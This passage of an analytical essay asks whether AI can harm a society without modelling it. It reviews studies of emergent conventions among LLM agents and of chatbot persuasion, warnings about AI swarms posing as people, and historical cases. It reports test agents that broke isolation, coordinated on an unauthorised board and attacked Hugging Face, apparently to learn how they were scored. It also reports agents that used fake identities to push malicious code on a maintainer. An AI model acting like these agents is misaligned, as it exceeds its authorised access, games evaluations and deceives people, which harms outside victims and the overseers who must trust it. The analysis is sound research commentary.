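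Groups of agents can also develop habits that none of the members had. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They repeatedly paired off agents from a group and asked both to choose a name from a list. The two scored points for choosing the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and could not see the whole group, but the groups still settled on a single name.

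Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the agents one at a time, so this is a clear case of interdependence. A committed minority could also make the group switch to another name. Agreeing on a name is much simpler than writing software together, though, because any name is as good as another and the agents only have to follow whatever has worked recently.

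### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened. The test's roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

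The number of participants does not by itself show that they worked as a team. If most of the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks, many of them might have attacked the same target for the same reasons even if each had been working alone.

This explanation is incomplete, because agents that exchange files on the board are doing more than acting alike. But the total, which averages about 58 messages and files per agent, doesn't show whether a few agents wrote most of them or whether anyone acted on them.

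Biswas and colleagues' definition suggests three things to look for. The agents' actions were interdependent, as Ann's and Ben's were, if one agent produced something that another needed for its next step. The agents had divided roles if they did different parts of the work and the parts fitted together. They were adjusting to one another if some changed their plans after reading a message and others then responded to the change. Complete records of what each agent read, wrote and did could establish the order of these events.

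Records are weaker evidence of what agents would have done without the board. An agent may read a suggestion and then do what it would have done anyway. To measure the board's effect, investigators would have to repeat the test many times in a sealed environment, with the board in only some of the runs. It would be easier to compare the agents that joined the attack with the roughly 500 that did not. If those 500 had similar tasks but saw fewer of the messages, that would suggest that the messages recruited agents, though it would not prove it.

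The incident is consistent with the poor results of the coding teams, because the two kinds of work tolerate failure differently. A piece of software can fail if one part clashes with another, while hundreds of agents looking for a way into a system need only a few of them to succeed. They can benefit from a shared board even if most of the messages are useless, because an agent that finds something can tell the others where it is. This loose form of interdependence requires much less mutual understanding than building software together.

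## How well AI systems persuade and deceive people

Agents that share files can attack a company together without understanding one another well. A machine may also be able to influence people without understanding them well. If so, it could affect a society in the way it intended even if it could not predict or simulate that society.

### Influence without a picture of the listener

A car saleswoman who hears that a customer has just had twins knows at once that a two-seater won't suit him. She has a representation of the listener and uses it to choose what to say. A recommendation algorithm, the program that picks the next video or post on a website, can get results by trial and feedback instead. In its simplest form, it shows people different clips and keeps a score for each:

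new score = old score + α(result − old score)

The result might be the number of minutes a viewer watched, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest viewing counts. If α is 0.1 and a clip has a score of 4, its score rises to 4.5 when someone watches it for 9 minutes. The program shows high-scoring clips more often, so it may end up showing mostly angry ones, though nothing in it represents anger.

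The score is a prediction, so even this program has a model of a sort, but it predicts how clips will do, not what viewers believe or want. Real recommendation systems also keep data about each user, so the two kinds of influence overlap. The difference matters most when circumstances change, because the saleswoman can change her pitch before she loses the sale, while the simple program adjusts only after it has lost some viewers.

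Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which a persuader needs to know what the listener knows and values. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A over B and C. The listener doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals and at first prefers C, but would choose B after learning all nine. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back those that favour B. Sometimes the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and sometimes had to find out by asking.

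The listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's model o3 and human persuaders won.

| Listener | o3, had to ask | People, had to ask | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
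| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to question the program, it did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. With people in assigned roles, it won about half the time, though it asked only 0.4 questions per game on average. The messages it sent in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The same was true of the human persuaders' messages, so people also didn't plan carefully when they didn't need to.

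Human listeners were easier to persuade than the program. They could say what they wanted to know without being asked, and when two options were equally good for them, they could choose the one the persuader wanted, whereas the program kept its first choice. In the games with assigned values, people never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, so o3 was not winning by tricking them into bad choices.

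The experiments with people were small. Moore and colleagues excluded 406 of 835 games because the listener's initial choice did not fit the listener's values, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. When persuaders had to ask, o3's lead over people was not statistically clear. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed with the program because it plans poorly over several steps or because the program was an unhelpful partner. Still, o3 was at least as good as people at persuading people, even though it failed to work out what a simple programmed listener knew and wanted.

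### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Early language models had modest effects on people's opinions. Messages written by GPT-3 raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4%, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), and comparisons with human-written messages gave mixed results.

Chatbots are more persuasive in conversation than when they write a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive,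 respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims that the models made. The table shows, in percentage points, how various changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
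| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher if later training was the same |
| Giving the model information about the listener | +0.4 | Not reported |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not statistically clear | +4.9 |
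| Telling a model to invent its facts | −0.7, not statistically clear | −2.5 |

The program in the second row works much like a recommendation algorithm. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one it rated highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need a large company's best model.

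Information about the listener helped much less. Putting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and asking sympathetically about their personal experience both rely on the listener's point of view, and both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But this doesn't show that the models ignored their listeners. In a conversation, a chatbot can answer the objection someone has just raised, which may be part of why it is more persuasive than a fixed message.

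The most persuasive models made more claims, and more of those claims were false. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A company that trained a chatbot only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without telling it to lie.

Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. About a third of the change remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The team ran similar experiments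 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025.

Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments based on facts again worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities, and that the chatbots made false claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in real politics because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Advance warning may make people more resistant, but paid participants also read arguments they would otherwise ignore.

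The effect on Trump voters was roughly four times that of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but those advertisements were tested in different studies and ran in different elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two directly, randomly assigning 5,267 people to a chatbot (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement or a placebo. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement. A direct comparison is better evidence than one across studies, but three issues and one model are too few to show that chatbots and advertisements are equally persuasive in general.

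### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers who had good reason to try hard. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people in Britain talked to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that avoided politics. They were not told whether they were talking to a person. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

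| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused | Further change the AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how well each of their conversations had gone and what the AI would have written instead. This coaching did not clearly make them more persuasive. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

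The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as the accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no bearing on whether the listener suspected lying.

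In the final experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

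The experiments tested strangers who communicated only in writing, so the canvassers could not smile at people, as they can on a doorstep, or draw on the trust that a friend builds over years. The researchers also prevented everyone from pasting in text, so the canvassers could not use prepared answers to keep up with the AI.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments clearly tested the comparison with trained people, and the AI was more persuasive. But the experiments measured whether people changed their minds about a policy, which is not an act and may not be against their interests.

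The donation experiment did measure an act, and giving money away is against a person's financial interest. But someone who wants to help children may be glad to have given 20 pence, and a gift of under a pound is weak evidence of whether an AI could talk somebody out of their savings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured acts, and found in a study of 14,779 British adults that conversations with AI got more people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. People who sign a petition for a cause they have come to support aren't acting against their own interests either.

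Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests in *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*. People answered quiz questions for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, including when following its advice cost people money. But the people it was compared with were online workers with a cash incentive, not trained persuaders.

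There is therefore evidence against both parts of the prediction, but it comes from different experiments. A full test would compare how well an AI and experienced salespeople can talk people into a choice that is clearly bad for them. Researchers could do this ethically by giving participants money to risk and repaying any losses afterwards. Until someone runs such a test, the prediction remains open, though it looks weaker than it did in 2025.

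### Can a machine fake a majority?

People are also influenced by what others seem to think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, warns mainly about groups of AI agents that pose as people, join online communities and coordinate to create a false appearance of consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to Africa. It describes how someone could give each persona a name, accent, religious symbols and political memories that mark it as a member of the community it targets.

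Granovetter's crowd shows how fake participants could start a riot without changing anyone's opinion. In his second version, one person throws a stone and nobody follows, because everybody else needs to see at least two others join first. If the crowd were online, one fake participant would make it look as if two had joined. The two people who need two others would then join, and soon all hundred would be rioting. If everyone else needed fifty others, one fake participant would have no effect, but an operator with thousands of fake accounts could start a riot in either crowd without knowing which kind it was.

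Lawless calls the *Science* article part of a "public fear campaign" in his April 2026 review. He objects to the article's proposal for an "AI Influence Observatory" of scientists and prefers "time-honored public debate", arguing that crowds can outperform experts if they have enough time. It is reasonable to worry that experts who decide which opinions are authentic could make mistakes or abuse their position, and that a government could use such a body against its critics.

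His evidence for debate comes from two citizens' boards that advise the US Department of Energy on nuclear waste. The board at Savannah River decided by majority vote, and the site has closed eight of its 51 tanks of highly radioactive waste. The board at Hanford required consensus, and the site has closed none of its 177. The sites may differ in many other ways, so the voting rule may not be the cause. More importantly, the board members can see who is in the room and count the votes. A swarm would interfere with that count, and majority rule offers no protection if nobody knows how many voters are real.

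The wisdom of crowds has a similar weakness. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, each with a typical error of 10 kg. If their errors are independent, the average of their guesses has a typical error of only 1 kg. In general, for n people with a typical error σ and a correlation ρ between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is:

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people influence one another enough to give a correlation of 0.2, the error rises to about 4.6 kg, and even asking a million people would not reduce it below about 4.5 kg. Personas that all push the same view could create this kind of dependence. Interdependence would then help a malicious AI, whereas Lawless expects it to defeat one.

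Schroeder and colleagues have the better argument about how a fake consensus could do harm, but they have not shown that one has done so on a large scale. They write that the impact of swarms is "not predetermined", and the paper on Africa also relies on scenarios and simulations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold conversations with voters, but these reports do not establish whether any votes changed.

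Evidence from real platforms is limited too. In an experiment revealed in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some of the accounts claimed false identities. A draft paper reported that the AI accounts changed people's minds several times as often as ordinary users did, but the researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry over the lack of consent. The episode shows that AI accounts can pass as people on a busy forum. But people go to this forum to have their views challenged, so they are unusually easy to persuade there.

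### The maintainer who refused the code

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that AI agents had tried to deceive a person outside a test. The Institute had given agents internet access in 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse safeguards switched off, took the other two.

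In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer noticed the problem and refused the code. The Institute had not seen deception this severe before, according to the legal news site Out-Law. None of the attempts succeeded, and the Institute knows of no real harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

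The attempt shows that an agent with a technical task may turn to social pressure without being told to. The agent also used a small version of the method that Schroeder and colleagues describe, since several people asking for the same change look more convincing than one. It must have had some idea of what might sway a maintainer, but it could have learned this from the many arguments between programmers in its training data. It didn't need to know much about this particular maintainer.

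The attempt failed because the maintainer could check the code, regardless of how many people seemed to want it. Someone chatting about immigration policy for 15 minutes can't check 37 claims that way. People may therefore resist deception much better when they can examine what they are asked to accept, though we can't tell from one refusal how often they resist it.

*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded to the incident by warning against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. If each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling a maintainer, an agent that makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If two maintainers check every change independently, the chance per attempt falls to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred falls to about 1%. Most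 of this protection disappears if the second maintainer trusts the first.

### A society that answers back

In a persuasion trial, a participant talks to one persuader for a few minutes and then reports an opinion. Outside the trial, the same person can ignore the message, ask a friend or hear from the other side. Suppose an AI held one conversation with each of 5% of a country's adults and had the effects measured in 2026. Average national opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that shift would remain some months later. That could decide a very close vote, but it is far from controlling what people think. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues identify as a question for future research.

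Opponents can use the same technology. If two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same voters, much of their influence may cancel out. A company that supplied both chatbots could still sway the result by deciding which positions they will argue for. People may also learn to distrust apparent majorities online, but they would then discount real ones too. This distrust would make a society harder to influence, but it could also make it harder for people to find out what their neighbours think.

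In a single conversation, an AI system can use trial and feedback instead of a model of the listener, but this method works less well on a whole society. A recommendation algorithm gets millions of results a day and can try again after each failure, but a national election gives one result every few years, and nobody can rerun it to find out which messages mattered. A campaign could train its system on daily measures such as polls or how often people share its posts, but a system that gets posts shared widely may be spreading them mainly among people who already agree.

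## Whether causing harm requires a model of society

Something with no intentions can do people enormous harm, unlike an election campaign, which succeeds only if people respond as its organisers intend. Between 1347 and 1351, the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. It emptied villages and left so few labourers that England passed laws to hold down their wages. The bacterium that caused it had no model of society or anything else. It is therefore a counterexample to the general idea behind Lawless and Sofge's unstated premise, that nothing can threaten a society unless it can model social interaction.

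The spread of a disease does depend on social interaction. For an infection that passes directly between people, the average number of people whom each case infects early in an outbreak is:

R = c × p × d

Here c is the number of contacts a person has each day, p is the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and d is the number of days a person stays infectious. With 10 contacts a day, a 5% chance per contact and 4 infectious days, R is 2, so cases double with every round of infection. If people halve their contacts, R falls to 1 and the outbreak stops growing. A virus can cause an outbreak without any record of c, which an epidemiologist needs in order to predict the outbreak.

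Someone could answer that a virus has a kind of model because evolution has fitted it to human habits, for instance by favouring viruses that make people cough. This stretches "model" to cover anything that acts successfully on people. If a virus has a model in that sense, so does a simple recommendation algorithm that keeps a score for each clip. The first premise would then stand, but the second, that AI cannot model social interaction, would be false.

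### What an off switch can prevent

A better reply is that people can oppose an AI in ways that medieval Europeans could not oppose the plague. Medieval Europeans had no effective plan against the disease because they didn't know what caused it, and they couldn't switch off the bodies in which the germ multiplied. AI runs on computers that people own, power and can disconnect. Once people saw an AI doing harm, they would try to stop it. To continue, the AI would have to anticipate their actions, which requires some model of them.

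This argument works well for a long struggle but is weaker for damage in general, because planned opposition doesn't always stop something that cannot plan. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind Covid-19 in January 2020, and governments closed schools and borders within months, yet millions of people died.

An off switch also prevents only the harm that would have come later. If harm builds up at a steady rate r, and people need a time T to notice it, decide what to do and do it, the damage by then is:

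D = r × T

In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because faulty software was buying and selling shares by mistake. The firm owned the computers and wanted to stop them, but confusion delayed the shutdown, and switching off the software did not recover the money.

The reply therefore holds when harm is slow and visible enough for people to interrupt and nobody is protecting the system that causes it. Harm that is quicker, or that somebody wants, can come from misuse, technical attack, accident or many systems reacting to one another. Each of these requires a different amount of social understanding, from a different source.

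### Misuse and the biology trial

When someone misuses an AI, that person supplies the social understanding. A swindler who has a chatbot write to pensioners already knows that grandparents will pay quickly if they think a grandchild is in trouble. The chatbot only has to write fluent letters, in any language and at any hour. Even if the swindler is considered the threat rather than the AI, a warning about AI can reasonably include harm that people could not do without it, or could not do on the same scale.

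The person's understanding of society doesn't have to be good either. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leader expected an apocalypse from which his followers would emerge as rulers, and he badly misjudged how Japan would react. The sect had also tried to make biological weapons but failed for technical reasons.

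AI might help the next such group with the technical part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this possibility. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stood in for making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

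The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even ten successes with language models against five without them would not have been significant on the same test.

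Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The models probably helped a little, but the pooled estimate makes a threefold improvement unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

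The trial is weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because developers have since released stronger models. It also tested novices working alone, and a trained biologist may benefit more or less. The obstacles the participants met were technical. They lacked laboratory skill, and the models often gave them wrong answers. No part of the work required an AI to understand how people deal with one another. If somebody did make and release a dangerous virus with an AI's help, that person would have chosen the victims, and the virus would spread without any model of society.

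### Attacks on computers

A technical attack may need little social understanding from anyone. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It copied itself between machines without anyone opening a message, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The part of the attack that depended most on how people would behave was the ransom demand, and it failed. It brought in well under $200,000, partly because word spread that victims who paid did not get their files back.

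WannaCry also partly supports the reply about off switches. A security researcher largely stopped it within a day by registering a web address that the program checked before running, but the damage in the hospitals had already happened.

People wrote WannaCry, and it contained no AI, but the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that find and exploit weaknesses themselves. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July, whereas the most serious attempt in the AI Security Institute's tests failed when it depended on convincing an open-source maintainer. Two incidents are too few to establish that technical methods work better than social ones, but they show that an agent can be quite good at breaking into computer systems while being poor at deceiving people.

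Many human attackers begin with deception, such as a false invoice that tricks an employee into giving away a password. This takes only a rough idea of what an office worker expects to receive, because an attacker can send the same invoice to ten thousand people and needs only one to believe it.

Doing lasting damage is harder than breaking in, because people repair their systems and find ways to manage without them. An attacker who wanted to hurt a whole society would have to know which systems the others depend on. But damage can also spread through these dependences without anyone having mapped them. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and the Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild most of its computer network while lorries queued outside its ports. American officials put the total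 cost at about $10 billion. The program had no representation of world trade. It copied itself to whatever machines it could reach, and the harm spread further because companies relied on one another.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

In an accident, the absence of social understanding can be part of the cause. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself for the taxi company Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

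| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
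| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

In its preliminary report in May 2018, the NTSB put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before. In its final report, it put both slightly closer to the impact.

The software predicted an object's movement partly from what objects of its kind usually do. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it, and treated unknown objects as stationary. It made no such default prediction for pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict from a person's observed movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

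Each time the software changed its classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. This second fault was not a failure of social understanding, since a program that extended her path in a straight line would have done better. The assumption about crosswalks, however, did show a lack of social understanding. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away and the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, so anyone who has watched people take short cuts would expect somebody to cross there.

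Uber used motorised dummies to train the people who supervised its cars to look out for jaywalkers, and its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The people responsible for the car knew how pedestrians behave, but the software that had to predict the woman's path did not include this knowledge.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could not prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow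 down gently.

Even if the software had braked immediately, Uber's limits would have kept the car from stopping in time. The software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, which slows a car by about 8 mph over 1.2 seconds. The car was about 22 metres from the woman and, without those limits, could have stopped in about 21 metres. If the brakes had been slightly delayed, it would still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph.

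The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

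The software's poor model of pedestrians is therefore only part of the explanation, but Uber also had a poor model of the operator it relied on to handle emergencies. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, which safety researchers call automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the autumn of 2017, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of what they were doing.

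Lawless's *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* treats the car and its operator in the same crash as a team of two that failed. He argues that a machine in such a team must be able to tell its human partner when it notices a change that affects their work, and should eventually recognise when that partner has become complacent. In Tempe, 5.4 seconds passed between the first detection and the alert. His analysis is a sensible guide to building safer machines, but it counts against the 2017 premise, because a machine that was bad at interdependence helped to kill someone and would have been less dangerous if it had been better at it.

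Uber's later changes support the same conclusion. It changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the new assumption about pedestrians contributed. Uber also reduced the danger without any better understanding of people, by limiting cars to 25 mph when it resumed testing. A car at that speed has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

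### The flash crash

Uber had a single program to correct, but there may not be one when many programs react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

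They traced the start to a large mutual fund group that wanted to protect itself against a fall in prices. At 2:32 p.m. it began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A program carried out the sale and was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it sold. Marron (2010) explains in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* that this rule was dangerous because the program's own sales increased trading volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

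A simplified version of the rule shows when such feedback gets out of hand. Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, that the program sells s contracts in a minute, and that each contract it sells sets off k further trades as dealers pass it on. In the next minute the program sells:

s′ = 0.09 × (B + (1 + k) × s)

If B is 10,000 and nobody passes the contracts on, the program settles at about 990 sales a minute. If each sale sets off five further trades, it settles at about 1,960, and if each sets off nine, at 9,000. Above about ten further trades per sale, the program's sales keep growing until something else stops them. The program used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but dealers passing the same contracts among themselves add a lot of volume without absorbing any of the sales.

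High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first built up a holding of about 3,300 of the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. By 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The selling speed cannot be the whole explanation, though. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. It finished the sale in 20 minutes, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 about twice as fast, while prices were recovering. Fast selling did the most harm when few buyers were left.

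In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in the E-mini on that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern while prices were falling as they had on the earlier days. Together with the other short-term dealers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the investor was selling. So the crash did not require any of these firms' computers to malfunction. Their habit of quickly selling whatever they bought was harmless on an ordinary day, but became dangerous when an investor was making an unusually large and hasty sale.

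An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise, so an off switch worked well in this market. But the fall had already spread to individual shares. In the next quarter of an hour, buyers and sellers made thousands of trades at absurd prices. SEC and CFTC staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares changed hands for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. By the end of the day, the main indices were down about 3%.

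Researchers still disagree about parts of this account. As Kirilenko and colleagues report, the market data firm Nanex argued that the large investor never placed orders that would execute immediately, while Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with misleading the rest of the market, on that day and others, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. If his orders mattered, some of the social understanding came from a person who understood how the programs would react.

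None of the programs in the official account modeled the market as a society of traders, and the regulators took almost five months to work out how the programs had affected one another. A slightly better model might have prevented the crash. Some months earlier, the same investor had made an equally large sale using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

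The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, and few people would call them AI. More capable systems could detect that they were driving the price down and stop. They could also make the fall worse if many firms used the same model and all received advice to sell at the same moment. Human traders can also sell together, as they did in 1929, but they act more slowly, which leaves more time for somebody to intervene.

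### How large the damage could be

All four routes can cause injury or serious loss even if the AI cannot model society, so the first premise is false for the smallest scale of danger. Whether they can threaten a society depends on how far the damage spreads and how long it lasts.

An accident with one car kills one or a few people, but a fault shared by many machines can do more harm. All of Uber's test cars of that model ran the same software, so a mistaken assumption about pedestrians was a danger wherever any of them encountered the same situation. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Stopping a system that ran a country's hospitals or electricity would be much harder, and a shared fault there could plausibly do lasting damage. Neither the Uber crash nor any other case here comes close to that.

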